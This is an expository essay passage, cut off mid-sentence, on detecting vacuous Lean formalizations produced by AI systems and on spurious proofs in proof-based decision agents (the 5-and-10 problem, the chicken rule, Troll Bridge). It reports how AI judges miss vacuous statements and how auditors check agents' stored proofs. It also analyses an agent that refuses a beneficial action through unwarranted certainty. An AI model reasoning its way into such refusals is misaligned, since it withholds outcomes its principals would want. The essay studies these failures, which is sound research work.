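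AI systems that translate mathematics into Lean also produce empty statements. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *LEAN-GAP*, gave six systems 1,966 exercises from a graduate algebra textbook and had another AI model judge the results. The judge rated between 1.3% and 20.2% of the output vacuous, depending on the system. With one attempt per exercise, GPT-5 produced at least one statement that compiled for 44.1% of the exercises. An agent built on GPT-5 that could read Lean's error messages and try again reached 95.5%. The judge rated a larger share of the agent's output vacuous (4.6% compared with 2.2%), but also a larger share faithful. Lee and colleagues did not calibrate the judge against experts and used its ratings only to compare systems.

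### The opaque-conclusion test

In October 2026, Mei and Douglas (2026), in *Beyond LLM Judge*, described a check that works on a finished Lean proof. Their project uses AI agents to translate the Digital Library of Mathematical Functions (DLMF), a reference work published by the US standards institute NIST, into Lean. The test has three steps:

1. Take a theorem and its proof.
2. Replace the theorem's conclusion with a meaningless placeholder, which Mei and Douglas call VacQ. Lean knows nothing about VacQ except that it is a statement.
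3. Ask Lean to check the same proof again.

If the proof still passes, it did not depend on the conclusion. The most likely explanation is that the hypotheses contradict each other, since anything follows from a contradiction. A small invented example shows how this works:

```
theorem example1 (x : ℤ) (h1 : x < 0) (h2 : x > 0) : x = 7 := by
  exfalso   -- set the conclusion aside and aim for a contradiction
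  omega     -- derive the contradiction from h1 and h2
```

Both lines still work when VacQ replaces "x = 7", so the test flags the proof. It would also flag the CombiBench proof, which derives a contradiction first and never uses the conclusion.

Like Kupferman and Vardi's procedure, the test replaces part of a statement and checks again. But a model checker can find a new justification for the altered property, while this test must reuse the original proof. In this respect it is closer to Namjoshi's, because it depends on the theorem's proof as well as its statement.

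A statement can also be empty because its conclusion is trivial and would hold under any hypotheses. Some of the output Lee and colleagues examined had the conclusion "True". The placeholder doesn't catch these statements, because a proof of "True" won't prove VacQ. Mei and Douglas look for them separately by trying Lean's simplest proof methods on the statement. A quick success is suspicious, but some good theorems have one-line proofs.

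### The zeros of the Fresnel integral

Formula 7.13.5 in the DLMF prompted Mei and Douglas to build the test. It describes the zeros of the Fresnel integral, the complex numbers where the function equals 0. The formula covers the zeros whose real and imaginary parts are both positive, and the DLMF lists them in order of increasing absolute value, or distance from 0. The Lean version assumed that the list contains all of these zeros and that their real parts increase from one zero to the next.

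These assumptions cannot both be true:

1. Far along the list, the zeros come arbitrarily close to the real axis, so their imaginary parts become arbitrarily small.
2. The function has a mirror symmetry. Swapping the real and imaginary parts of a zero gives another zero.
3. There are therefore zeros with arbitrarily small positive real parts, including one whose real part is smaller than that of the first zero on the list.
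4. That zero must also be on the list, because the list is complete. But every later zero on the list has a larger real part than the first one, which is a contradiction.

An AI judge had approved the Lean version as a faithful translation, and the proof compiled, but a review of the proof then revealed the contradiction. When Mei and Douglas later ran all their methods on this statement, every AI judge and scoring model accepted it, and only the vacuity check flagged it. They designed the check with this case in mind, so its success here is an illustration, not an independent test. The judges' failure is more informative. The mistake of ordering complex numbers by real part is easy to overlook, and seeing why it matters takes some knowledge of where the zeros lie.

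### Error rates for the whole method

The vacuity check is one of three parts of Mei and Douglas's method. In another, AI models compare the Lean statement with the original, both directly and after translating the Lean statement back into English. The third numerically evaluates the two sides of a formula at sample points. The method accepts a statement only if none of the three finds a problem.

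Mei and Douglas tested the method on three sets of statements with known labels: one from their own DLMF project, undergraduate problems from ProofNet, and graduate-level problems from Beyond Compilation. Their main measure is the accepted-error rate, the share of a method's accepted statements that are incorrect. The table shows in brackets the share of correct statements that the method wrongly flagged.

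| Method | DLMF project | Beyond Compilation | ProofNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mei and Douglas's three-part method | 4.8% (45.1%) | 1.9% (38.4%) | 9.2% (14.7%) |
| GPT-5.5 as a single judge | 15.7% (17.6%) | 4.4% (11.4%) | 14.8% (8.0%) |
| Opus 4.6 as a single judge | 31.0% (12.1%) | 9.2% (3.3%) | 21.4% (0.6%) |
| LeanScorer, an AI judge that scores each component | 10.8% (54.4%) | 4.0% (31.4%) | 12.6% (27.6%) |

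The three-part method let through the smallest share of errors on every set, but it also flagged many more correct statements than a single judge did. Strictness alone does not explain the result, because on the DLMF and ProofNet sets LeanScorer flagged even more correct statements and still accepted more errors. The DLMF comparison somewhat favors the three-part method, because 76 of the incorrect statements in that set were added after the project's own numerical or vacuity checks had exposed them.

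These rates provide little information about the opaque-conclusion test, which needs a finished proof. The statements in ProofNet and Beyond Compilation have none, so only the search for trivial proofs could run on them. That search raised 27 flags across the two sets, and 13 were false alarms.

The DLMF set includes 20 statements to which Mei and Douglas deliberately added impossible hypotheses. GPT-5.5 flagged all 20. The vacuity check flagged none, presumably because these statements had no finished proofs either. Planted contradictions may be easier for an AI judge to detect than the one in the Fresnel formula. The vacuity check supplements reading the statement, and Mei and Douglas acknowledge that it can miss a subtly vacuous proof.

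### Showing that the hypotheses can hold

A proof can pass the opaque-conclusion test even when the theorem is empty because one of its hypotheses can never be satisfied. If the hypothesis is false for reasons that play no part in the proof, the proof can use it in the ordinary way to reach the intended conclusion, and Lean will reject the version with the placeholder.

In *The LeBrun–Salamon Conjecture Is True in Dimensions up to 56*, Daura Serrano, Gohr and colleagues (2026) proved part of a conjecture in geometry and checked much of the argument in about 240,000 lines of Lean. The Lean theorem takes up to 17 results from earlier literature as hypotheses. Daura Serrano and colleagues call vacuity the most important failure that successful compilation cannot rule out. They say it could arise if their definitions describe geometric objects that don't exist, or if one of the 17 results is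 false as they wrote it in Lean.

They could rule out the first possibility by constructing one of the known examples in Lean and showing that it satisfies the definitions. It would serve as an interesting witness, because it would show that the theorem applies to something. They had not yet built one, but they consider doing so more important than reducing the number of assumed results.

To test for the second possibility, Daura Serrano and colleagues had an AI agent, GPT-6 Astra, spend several hours trying to derive a stronger theorem than they thought reachable, or to refute one of the 48 results they then assumed. It failed to prove the stronger theorem but found wrong claims in two of the 48. One was an error in the published literature that the Lean version had reproduced correctly, and the other was a translation mistake. They corrected both and later proved many of the other assumed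 results in Lean, but they still describe their evidence against vacuity as indirect.

In *Algebraic World Model*, Pan, Yuan and colleagues (2026) describe an AI agent that plays an unfamiliar game, writes the rules it has inferred as a Lean model, and proves whether a level can be won. To test a separate audit of theorem statements, they inserted six vacuous theorems, each with premises that nothing could satisfy or an empty set of starting positions. Lean's kernel does not reject such theorems, but the audit flagged all six. The test shows that the audit can catch these forms of vacuity, but not how many others it would miss, because the sample was small and the team that ran the audit also chose the errors.

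The audit and the kernel together caught none of the 18 errors that Pan and colleagues planted in the rules of the game models, and none of six theorems about the wrong goal or the wrong version of a model. A theorem of this kind can have satisfiable premises and a proof that uses its conclusion. In one run without any planted error, the agent proved that winning a level takes at least 20 units, when the true minimum was 19. It had missed the rule that the player's block also collects fuel when it grows onto the fuel. The proof was valid for the agent's model, and only further play revealed that the game worked differently.

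## Inspecting an agent's proof and code from outside

An auditor who has run a proof-searching agent knows which action it chose, which the agent had not proved when it made the choice. Suppose the agent that chose between $5 and $10 returned 10. PA can prove the result of any calculation that finishes, so a line-by-line transcript of the run becomes a proof of A() = 10, and hence of A() ≠ 5. By explosion, PA then proves every implication that starts from "A() = 5". The agent never reached this proof because it checks proofs only up to a fixed length, and a transcript of the whole search is longer than any of those proofs. The auditor has no such limit, so they learn nothing by checking which outcomes PA can prove for the rejected action.

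The program that always returns Low shows how this misleads an outside evaluator, because proof search may name Med as its best action. Soares and Fallenstein's procedure names the first action for which PA proves that returning it gives the best payoff, 3. PA proves this for both High and Med because the program never returns either, so the answer depends on which action the procedure tries first. If it tries High first, it names the action that really pays 3, but the proof still relies only on the fact that the program never returns High.

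The procedure is safer when it evaluates itself, because naming an action is then the same as taking it. If it named an action that PA had proved it would not take, PA would have proved a falsehood. An auditor lacks this protection because its verdict does not affect what the agent does. Soares and Fallenstein also wonder whether it makes sense to ask what would happen if a constant program "chose" High, and whether a rock with "Low" written on it is an agent.

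An auditor therefore has to examine the derivation that the agent used, not the set of sentences that PA can prove.

### Four checks on every stored pair

The auditor needs the stored pairs, the proof behind each one and the code of U. The pairs for rejected actions matter most. The agent makes the "if" part true for the action it takes, so that pair is reliable even when the comparison is worthless. For each stored pair (a, u), the auditor can make four checks:

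1. Exclusion check: does the proof establish A() ≠ a and rely on it?
2. Opaque-conclusion test: does the proof still pass when a meaningless placeholder replaces "U() = u", as in Mei and Douglas's test for Lean?
3. Conflict check: does PA also prove a different outcome for the same action? U returns only one number, so two outcomes together imply A() ≠ a.
4. Branch check: does the proof use the part of U's code that runs when A returns a?

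For a straightforward legitimate proof the answers are no, no, no and yes.

The conflict check needs a length limit when the agent is an ordinary program. Without one, the transcript of the run produces a conflict for every rejected action. The limit the agent used is a reasonable choice. Agents with a halting oracle don't need a limit, because PA cannot in general prove the oracle's answers, so a transcript of the run is not a proof in PA.

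### The checks applied to Agents 0-0 and 20-20

Agents 0-0 and 20-20 both take action 2 and receive 10, but they store different outcomes for action 1, which really pays 5. Agent 0-0 stores 0, which has this proof:

1. A() ≠ 1, by the Löb argument about the agent's own search.
2. Therefore "A() = 1 implies U() = 0", because the "if" part is false.

Agent 20-20 stores 5, which has a different kind of proof:

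1. Suppose A() = 1.
2. U then runs its branch for action 1, which returns 5.
3. Therefore "A() = 1 implies U() = 5".

If a placeholder replaces "U() = 0" in Agent 0-0's proof, step 2 still works. In Agent 20-20's proof, the branch returns 5, which does not support the placeholder, so the altered proof fails.

| Check | 0-0, action 1 (stored 0) | 0-0, action 2 (stored 10) | 20-20, action 1 (stored 5) | 20-20, action 2 (stored 10) |
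|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relies on A() ≠ a | yes | no | no | no |
| Survives the placeholder | yes | no | no | no |
| PA proves another outcome | yes, 5 | no | no | no |
| Uses U's branch for a | no | yes | yes | yes |

An auditor who looked only at the winning action would clear both agents. The auditor also has to check the right branch of U's code. Agent 0-0's Löb argument uses only the branch for action 2, to work out what the agent could store for that action.

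Benson-Tilsen's agents receive only a "yes" or "no" from the oracle, so the auditor has to supply these proofs. This does no harm for the pairs in the table. PA does not prove that Agent 20-20 avoids either action, so there is no empty proof about that agent. For Agent 0-0 and action 1, any proof of 0 conflicts with the 5 that follows from U's code.

The agent that tries 5 first for both actions is harder to judge. PA can prove the agent's stored 5 for action 1 both from U's branch and from the fact that the agent does not take action 1. The oracle's "yes" doesn't correspond to either proof. The conflict check shows that an empty proof was available, but no derivation was recorded that could settle which proof mattered.

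### False alarms and missed cases

A text search is a poor way to do the exclusion check. In the original $5 and $10 world, U tests for action 10 first, so the legitimate proof about action 5 contains the line "A() ≠ 10". This line is harmless because it follows from the assumption that A() = 5. Even the line "A() ≠ 5" would be harmless if the rest of the proof never used it.

A proof can also be empty without stating what the agent will choose. *Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe* imagines an agent that pictures a number only when it is about to choose that number. Brain scans show that it will picture 5. If it chose 10, it would picture 10, which contradicts the scans, so any payoff follows from choosing 10. The proof never states that the agent will not choose 10. The same problem arises if a perfect predictor replaces the mental picture. The opaque-conclusion test catches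 both versions, because the contradiction proves the placeholder as easily as any payoff.

But the opaque-conclusion test can miss a proof that applies Löb's theorem directly to the sentence it is proving. In cousin_it's world with the proof searcher Q, the proof of X depends on Q looking for exactly that sentence. If the auditor replaces "U() ≤ 5" with a placeholder, the sentence no longer matches the one Q looks for, so the proof fails. The proof therefore passes the test because its conclusion mattered, even though its claim about other actions is empty. The auditor can find the fault by testing the inner step, where the proof moves from "A returned 1" to a claim about what happens if A returns something else. Testing inner steps also causes false alarms, since sound proofs by cases often dismiss an impossible case by contradiction.

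The branch check raises a false alarm when the action makes no difference. If U returns 7 whatever the agent does, a proof that U() = 7 also establishes "A() = 5 implies U() = 7" without using the premise A() = 5. A commenter on *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* thought such unconditional proofs were probably acceptable. That seems right, because the action would in fact yield 7.

In the same discussion, another commenter proposed counting an implication as serious if its proof needs no knowledge of A. cousin_it replied that the code of U may not divide neatly into A and everything else. If U contains a disguised copy of A, a legitimate proof has to use A's code to recognize the copy. The auditor must therefore distinguish between using the code to find where the agent's action has effects and using it to predict the action. The commenter also suggested dismissing an implication if its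 "if" part has a short disproof or its "then" part has a short proof. However, *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* illustrates that proof length is an unreliable guide.

### Requiring a proof to use the "if" part

Relevance logics are systems designed to exclude implications whose two parts have nothing to do with each other. They reject the inference from "not P" to "P implies Q". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Relevance Logic* explains that the two parts of a provable implication must share at least one basic sentence, but that this requirement does not exclude every irrelevant implication. A stricter method, due to Alan Anderson and Nuel Belnap, records which assumptions each line of a proof really uses. For the $5 bill, the record looks like this:

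| Line | Sentence | Assumptions used |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A() = 5 | 1 |
| 2 | A() = 5 implies U() = 5, from U's code | 2 |
| 3 | U() = 5 | 1, 2 |

A proof may conclude "A() = 5 implies U() = 5" only if assumption 1 appears in the record for U() = 5. If someone adds an unused assumption to the proof, its number isn't recorded at line 3, so unused lines no longer cause a false alarm. Anderson and Belnap also prevent someone from joining an unused assumption to the conclusion with "and" and then separating them again, because they allow "and" only between lines that used the same assumptions.

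The method has drawbacks. Mainstream relevance logics block explosion by rejecting the inference from "P or Q" and "not P" to Q, which the Stanford Encyclopedia describes as one of their most controversial features. They also reject the inference from Q alone to "P implies Q", so they would rule out the harmless proof in the world that always pays 7.

Arithmetic causes a more serious problem, because a proof can make real use of a false equation. *A Fresh Look at Relevant Number Theory* (Slaney, 2024) describes R♯, a theory that combines the axioms of Peano arithmetic with the relevance logic R. In R♯, a = b implies c = d exactly when the difference between a and b divides the difference between c and d, so 0 = 1 implies every equation.

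Suppose such a theory treats A() and U() as numerical terms and has proved that both equal 10. Assuming A() = 5 then gives 5 = 10. Subtracting 5 from both sides gives 0 = 5, and because 10 is a multiple of 5, it follows that 10 = 0 and so U() = 0. This proves that taking the $5 bill pays nothing, and the proof uses the "if" part, A() = 5, throughout. If the designer had numbered the actions 1 and 2, the same reasoning would give 0 = 1, from which any payoff follows.

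One remedy is to drop contraction, the rule that lets a proof use an assumption twice while counting it once. Slaney reports that a = b then implies c = d only when the difference between a and b equals the difference between c and d. This blocks the step to 10 = 0, but 5 = 10 still implies 10 = 15, so one can still derive a payoff of $15 for the $5 bill.

R♯ also fails to prove some theorems of PA. Slaney discusses a stronger theory that recovers them, but in that theory every false equation implies every other equation, which makes empty estimates easier to obtain. Relevance logic is therefore more useful for annotating a proof the auditor already has than for serving as the theory in which the agent searches. *Thoughts on Modeling Naturalized Logic Decision Theory Problems in Linear Logic* offers the simpler diagnosis that designers are using a logical "if" in place of a counterfactual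 one and shouldn't be surprised by its limits.

### The chicken rule

If the agent's code excludes empty implications altogether, the auditor doesn't have to look for them in each proof. The chicken rule is the best-known way to do this. Nesov devised it in 2011, in the words "To avoid confusion, immediately perform any action that implies absurdity". He later pointed out that it gives a much neater result when the agent has a halting oracle, and cousin_it wrote up the combination:

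```
A():
    for each action a:
        if PA proves "A() is not a": return a
    for each action a:
        find a number u such that PA proves "A() = a implies U() = u"
        (if there is none, give up)
    return the action with the largest u
```

The name refers to the game in which two drivers head towards each other and each waits for the other to swerve. The rule looks self-destructive, since it tells the agent to take an action whatever the payoff. But if PA is sound, the agent never has to carry it out:

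1. Suppose PA proves that the agent does not take some action.
2. The agent then takes an action that PA has proved it does not take.
3. PA has therefore proved a falsehood, which is impossible if PA is sound.
4. So PA has no proof that excludes any action, and no empty implication can enter the comparison.

For the $5 and $10 bills, U's code provides proofs of the true payoffs. A proof of any other payoff would contradict the true one and so imply that the agent doesn't take that action, which step 4 rules out. The agent therefore compares 10 with 5. The agent is still deterministic, but cousin_it writes that the oracle puts determinism "just out of the formal system's reach".

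An auditor who finds this rule should check that it comes before the comparison, covers every action and searches thoroughly enough. If the agent limits proof length, the limit must be higher for the rule than for the comparison, as in Nesov's bounded version.

The auditor also has to check that the theory is sound, and consistency is not enough. Take the theory S that consists of PA plus the false axiom "PA is inconsistent". S is consistent if PA is. A derivation in the comments on cousin_it's post shows what happens to an agent that uses such a theory and applies the rule to action a and then to action b:

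1. S proves that S is inconsistent, and hence that S proves A() ≠ a.
2. S therefore proves that the rule makes the agent take a, and so S proves A() ≠ b.
3. S is in fact consistent, so it does not prove A() ≠ a, and the rule does nothing at action a.
4. At action b, the rule finds the proof from step 2, and the agent takes b.

The payoffs don't affect this decision. If b happens to be the better action, the agent decides correctly but without a legitimate reason, even though its code contains a chicken rule.

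### What Corollary 4.6 covers

Benson-Tilsen gets the same protection without a separate rule by putting a symbol that counts as larger than every number at the top of each list of outcomes. The argument is the same as for Agent 20-20. The agent would store the symbol only for an action that PA had proved it would not take. It would then take such an action, so PA would have proved a falsehood.

By Corollary 4.6, no other way of ordering the lists guarantees the best action whatever the payoffs, unless every list starts with the highest possible outcome. To see why, take the action whose list starts lowest, and suppose that some possible outcome is higher than that starting point. If another action actually yielded that higher outcome, it would dominate the first action, and PA would prove that the agent does not take the first action. The agent would then reject the first action however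 high its actual outcome was.

Benson-Tilsen's title for the corollary, "Playing chicken with the universe is the only way to win", is broader than the result. The corollary applies to agents that have a halting oracle and know the fixed order of their lists, in worlds where the payoff depends only on the action and PA can prove each payoff. It does not cover agents that read the shortest proofs first. The lack of a guarantee also does not count against a particular decision. For example, if outcomes up to 100 are possible, Agent 20-20 does not meet the condition, but it still compares 10 with 5 in its own world.

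### Objections to the chicken rule

Benson-Tilsen is uneasy about the rule because the agent appears to sabotage its self-knowledge. It is also unclear whether the agent would keep the rule if it could rewrite its code. An auditor who finds the rule in an agent that can modify itself therefore knows only that the rule was present when the agent made the decision under review.

*Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe* objects that the rule does not stop proofs about things that go along with the action, such as the number the agent pictures. This objection is less convincing for an agent with an oracle. If PA proves that the agent will not picture 10, and that choosing 10 requires picturing it, then PA also proves that the agent does not choose 10, and the rule applies. The objection matters if the rule's search stops before that extra step. The post's wider complaint, that the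 rule avoids one kind of contradiction without defining what would have happened if the agent had acted differently, is harder to answer.

An agent that reasons with probabilities estimates an action's value by conditioning on taking it, so the estimate is undefined if the action has probability 0. The natural counterpart of the chicken rule is to take any such action immediately. Benson-Tilsen warns that in one framework, by Paul Christiano and colleagues, this rule may give the action only an infinitesimal probability.

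Giving an action a small positive probability does not ensure a good estimate of its value either. Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent that almost certainly takes a poor action and takes the best one only if cosmic rays hit it. If it takes the best action, it has probably been damaged, so it would pay a lot to have itself reset. Its estimate for the best action then reflects the action's likely cause as well as its effects.

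Adding random behaviour doesn't solve the problem in general. A commenter on cousin_it's post proposed imagining that each copy of the agent has a small, independent chance of acting at random. This works for the two bills, but in Newcomb's problem the predictor runs a second copy. If an agent that almost certainly takes both boxes randomly takes one, the predictor's copy has probably still taken both, so the box is probably empty and taking one box appears to be worth nothing. cousin_it noted that the two copies would have to randomize together, which is unrealistic in problems such as the Prisoner's Dilemma.

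*Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* proposes replacing the rule with a different comparison. For each action, the agent considers a copy of itself that takes that action immediately on reaching the decision, then tries to prove which copy does best. The copy does take the action, so the "if" part isn't false. A commenter pointed out that this brings back a clean boundary between the decision process and the rest of the world. Benson-Tilsen accepts that a similar method evaluates actions correctly when payoffs depend only on the action, but prefers to study agents that can use logic to recognize other copies of themselves.

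### A standard for the observer

*Third-person counterfactuals* distinguishes an agent's question about its own options from an observer's question about what another agent should have done. Fallenstein tries to define what the observer should count as the result of an action the agent did not take. An earlier theorem about these agents concerned whether a different agent would have done better, whereas Fallenstein wants to know whether the same agent would have done better with a different action.

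The definition uses provability logic, which describes what PA can prove about its own proofs. Action a leads to outcome u if two conditions hold:

- PA proves "A() = a implies U() = u".
- PA does not prove A() ≠ a.

If PA proves A() ≠ a, the observer has "not enough counterfactuals" and gives no answer. If PA neither rules out the action nor proves any outcome for it, the counterfactuals are "ambiguous". This can happen when the payoff depends on PA's consistency, which PA cannot prove.

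For the program that always returns Low, the definition gives no answer about High or Med, which is better than naming Med. Fallenstein thinks this is reasonable. If an agent is just a constant, nothing shows which constants in the world's code refer to the agent.

A problem is "fully informative" if every action leads to some outcome. In such a problem, Fallenstein calls an agent optimal if no other action leads to a better outcome than the one it took. An agent always meets this standard if it searches for a proof that some action leads to the best outcome, then the next best, and so on. It cannot find such a proof for an outcome better than any that the actions lead to, and it stops when it finds one for the best outcome they do lead to.

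This standard distinguishes the two agents in the running example. For Agent 20-20, action 1 leads to 5 and action 2 leads to 10, so the problem is fully informative and the agent is optimal. For Agent 0-0, PA excludes action 1, so the definition gives no outcome for that action.

Fallenstein also introduces a weaker condition, because an agent may provably reject one action and still get the best possible outcome from another. A problem is "sufficiently informative" if it is fully informative or if PA proves that some action yields the best possible outcome. An agent that gets this outcome then counts as optimal. Agent 0-0 passes if no outcome above 10 is possible. Passing under the weaker condition shows that the agent's action was correct, but not that the agent had a legitimate reason for it.

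The definition is little help with an ordinary program that halts. PA can prove what such a program returns, so it rules out every other action, and the observer has "not enough counterfactuals" for each of them. The definition gives useful answers only when PA cannot prove what the agent will choose.

Even in some fully informative problems, Fallenstein notes, the agent takes an action that is optimal under the definition but intuitively a mistake. The second condition excludes empty implications, but a proof can mislead without being empty. In Troll Bridge, for example, the proof relies on an inference from the agent's action to a fault in the agent, yet the stored pair passes all four checks.

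## Proofs that are not empty but reason backwards from the action

A backward proof assumes that the agent takes an action, infers that something must be wrong with an agent that would take it, and derives a bad outcome from that fault.

### Troll Bridge

The best-known backward proof comes from the Troll Bridge problem. Sam Eisenstat found the result, and Abram Demski presents it in *Troll Bridge*. A traveler can cross a bridge or take a worse route through a stream. A troll blows up the bridge if the traveler crosses "for a dumb reason", and otherwise does nothing. In the formal version, the dumb reason is an inconsistency in PA, the theory the agent reasons in.

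```
U():
    if A() = cross:
        if PA is inconsistent: return −10
        otherwise: return 10
    otherwise: return 0

A():
    for each outcome u, in the order 10, 0, −10:
        for each action a, in the order cross, stay:
            if PA proves "A() = a implies U() = u": return a
    return stay
```

The agent has a halting oracle and tries the best outcome first, which protects it from empty proofs as it protected Agent 20-20. Let S be the sentence "A() = cross implies U() = −10". PA proves S as follows:

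1. Suppose PA proves S.
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses.
3. PA easily proves that staying yields 0, so the search ends at outcome 0 at the latest. The agent therefore crosses only if PA proves that crossing implies 10 or that crossing implies 0.
4. By step 1, PA also proves that crossing implies −10. U returns only one number, so PA proves A() ≠ cross.
5. From A() ≠ cross, PA proves that crossing implies 10. This is the first sentence the agent looks for, so the agent crosses, and PA can verify that it does. PA therefore proves A() = cross as well, which makes PA inconsistent.
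6. The agent crosses and PA is inconsistent, so the troll blows up the bridge and U returns −10.
7. Steps 2 to 6 derive U() = −10 from the assumption that the agent crosses. This is S, so S is true if PA proves it.
8. PA can carry out all of this reasoning from the code of the two programs, which gives PA ⊢ □S → S.
9. By Löb's theorem, PA ⊢ S.

Since PA is consistent, it doesn't prove a better outcome for crossing. The agent finds the proof that staying yields 0, so it stays. A program that always crossed, without reasoning, would receive 10.

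Demski's version first assumes that the agent crosses, then that PA proves S, and applies Löb's theorem while still assuming that the agent crosses. A commenter pointed out that this isn't valid in general, because the theorem requires an unconditional proof of □S → S. The order above avoids the problem because step 7 has already made the assumption about crossing the "if" part of S.

### How the proof passes the four checks

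An auditor who applies the four checks to the pair (cross, −10) gets the answers that a legitimate proof would give:

- Exclusion check: no. Step 4 contains the claim that PA proves A() ≠ cross, but only under two suppositions. The line "A() ≠ cross" never stands on its own, and PA has no proof of it.
- Opaque-conclusion test: the proof fails with a placeholder, as a good proof should. "Crossing implies VacQ" does not conflict with "crossing implies 10", so step 4 breaks down.
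- Conflict check: no. If PA proved a different outcome for crossing, it would prove A() ≠ cross, and by step 5 it would be inconsistent.
- Branch check: yes. Step 6 uses the part of U's code that runs when the agent crosses.

The opaque-conclusion test gives this result, even though the proof passes through an inconsistency, because the sentence "PA is inconsistent" is not itself a contradiction from which anything follows. It is a claim about numbers that PA cannot refute. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove VacQ along with everything else, but that would not make VacQ true. The proof gets from the inconsistency to −10 only because a line in U's code connects them, and no line connects the inconsistency to VacQ. For the same reason, testing the inner steps separately does not help here, although it exposed the spurious proof in cousin_it's world.

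### A reasonable refusal and an unreasonable certainty

In *Troll Bridge*, Demski objects to the agent's reasoning, not to its decision to stay. Caution is understandable, because an agent that acts only on proofs cannot prove that its own logic is consistent, and so cannot prove that the bridge is safe. The agent should be unsure what would happen if it crossed, but it is certain that the bridge would blow up. It also reasons as if crossing could make PA inconsistent, although no action can affect whether PA is consistent.

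An auditor who checked only whether staying was a defensible choice, or whether the proof was valid and non-empty, would approve this agent. The agent's error was to compare 0 for staying with −10 for crossing, when the troll would in fact have let it pass.

The troll is part of the agent's environment, and it audits the agent's reasons. Unlike any human auditor, it knows whether PA is consistent. The agent would pass this audit but can't prove that it would, so it never crosses.

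Like any auditor, the troll needs a definition of a bad reason, and commenters questioned how Demski chooses one. One objected that the argument depends too much on the agent's exact code, especially on what the agent does when its search fails. Demski replied that the troll's rule can change to suit the agent, since the aim is to punish whatever that agent's designers would agree is a dumb reason. Another commenter proposed a single rule for all agents, under which crossing is dumb whenever there is a proof that it turns out badly. Demski objected that this assumes the answer, because a troll that punishes everyone who disregards such proofs cannot show whether they are a good guide to action.

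### An agent that weighs risks

One might expect a less cautious agent to cross, since the likely gain of 10 should outweigh a small chance of inconsistency. Demski therefore considers an agent whose probability distribution P assigns 0 to anything its logic refutes, and so 1 to anything its logic proves.

```
A():
    if P(cross) = 0: return cross
    if P(stay) = 0: return stay
    otherwise: return the action with the higher expected outcome
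        (in a tie, stay)
```

The first two lines are the chicken rule for probabilities. The troll now blows up the bridge if the agent crosses because of the first line. With S as before, the proof is shorter:

1. Suppose the agent's logic proves S, and suppose the agent crosses.
2. The agent is certain of anything its logic proves, so it expects −10 from crossing and 0 from staying. It can't have crossed because crossing looked better.
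3. It must have crossed because P(cross) = 0, so the troll blows up the bridge and U returns −10.
4. So if the logic proves S, then S is true. By Löb's theorem, the logic proves S.

The agent is now certain that crossing leads to −10, so it stays. The argument would be the same if the explosion's payoff were only −0.000001. But an agent that assigned the fault a probability p would then value crossing at 10(1 − p) − 0.000001p, which is positive unless p exceeds about 99.99999%. Demski concludes that the agent is wrong to stay, whereas the purely logical agent only reasoned badly.

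A commenter thought that an agent uncertain about logic would be safe, because it could cross based on a rough estimate. Demski answered that once such an agent sees the proof, it becomes certain of the conclusion. Similarly, Demski and Garrabrant note that an agent that is 95% sure it faces the 5-and-10 problem can make the usual mistake within that 95%.

Learning from experience does not reliably solve the problem either. Suppose the agent faces the bridge many times and occasionally acts at random to explore. Demski treats random exploration as a relative of the chicken rule, because both make the agent take actions it would otherwise avoid, and lets the troll punish it. The same kind of proof then applies. Demski reports, without giving the proof, that an agent built on logical induction might cross successfully many times, receive 10 each time, and then discover the argument and stop.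 (Logical induction is a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical sentences that have no proof yet, using a simulated market in which traders bet on them.)

An ordinary learning agent that doesn't reason about proofs is less vulnerable. If it starts out confident that crossing is good, it crosses, does well and keeps crossing. It can fail to cross if it starts out pessimistic and the troll punishes every attempt to explore, but that failure depends on its initial beliefs. The proof-based agent in Troll Bridge refuses to cross whatever its initial beliefs are.

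Demski calls the result a catch-22. A chicken rule protects an agent from empty proofs, which are much more common, but exposes it to proofs that treat the rule as the explanation for its action.

### A fully informative problem with the wrong information

Troll Bridge involves an agent that doubts its own logic. Fallenstein found a simpler case in which the payoff depends on whether PA can rule out an action:

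```
U():
    if A() = 2: return 5
    if PA proves A() ≠ 1: return 0
    otherwise: return 10
```

If an agent takes action 1, PA can't prove that it doesn't, because PA proves no falsehoods. So any agent that takes action 1, such as a program that always returns 1, receives 10. But an agent that searches for the best outcome first, like the one in Troll Bridge, takes action 2 and receives 5.

Let T be the sentence "if A() = 1, then PA proves A() ≠ 1". It sounds absurd, but PA proves it:

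1. Suppose PA proves T. By U's code, PA then proves "A() = 1 implies U() = 0".
2. Suppose the agent takes action 1. PA proves that action 2 yields 5, so the agent takes action 1 only if PA proves that action 1 implies 10 or 5.
3. Either outcome conflicts with 0, so PA proves A() ≠ 1.
4. So if PA proves T, then T is true. By Löb's theorem, PA proves T, and hence that action 1 implies 0.

Fallenstein explains this using models of PA, which are structures in which PA's axioms are true. The ordinary natural numbers are one model, but others have extra elements that can act as proofs that don't really exist. When the agent proves that an action leads to an outcome, the outcome holds in every model where the agent takes that action. The chicken rule guarantees at least one such model, but only because the model contains a "proof" that the agent won't take the action. In this problem, every model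 in which the agent takes action 1 contains such a "proof", and action 1 yields 0 in all of them.

This defeats the standard that Fallenstein proposed for an outside observer. PA proves an outcome for each action and excludes neither action, so the problem is fully informative. By the definition, action 1 leads to 0 and action 2 leads to 5, and the agent counts as optimal. The observer gets a definite answer instead of a warning that the counterfactuals are ambiguous, and has no sign that the answer is wrong.

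Fallenstein's proof covers agents that use PA. An agent with a stronger theory may do better in this world, but one can build a corresponding world for that theory.

### Short proofs as a sign of a good reason

Since validity and non-emptiness are not enough, an auditor might look at the proofs' length. In the simple $5 and $10 world, the natural proofs are short, and a proof that works by predicting the agent's choice can be much longer. At a 2015 Machine Intelligence Research Institute workshop, Scott Garrabrant conjectured more generally that if the shortest proof of "P implies Q" is much shorter than the shortest proof of "P implies not-Q", then Q is a legitimate counterfactual consequence of P.

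Garrabrant deliberately left "legitimate", "much shorter" and the proof system informal. The conjecture was meant as a sufficient condition, not a definition. Participants, who nicknamed it the "trolljecture", tried for some time to find a counterexample and failed.

Eisenstat then found one. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* gives this version:

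```
U():
    if A() = 1:
        if PA is consistent: return 10
        otherwise: return 0
    otherwise: return 5

A():
    if PA proves "A() = 1 implies U() = 10": return 1
    otherwise: return 2
```

PA proves that action 1 implies 0. A slightly simplified form of Eisenstat's argument, all of which PA can carry out, is:

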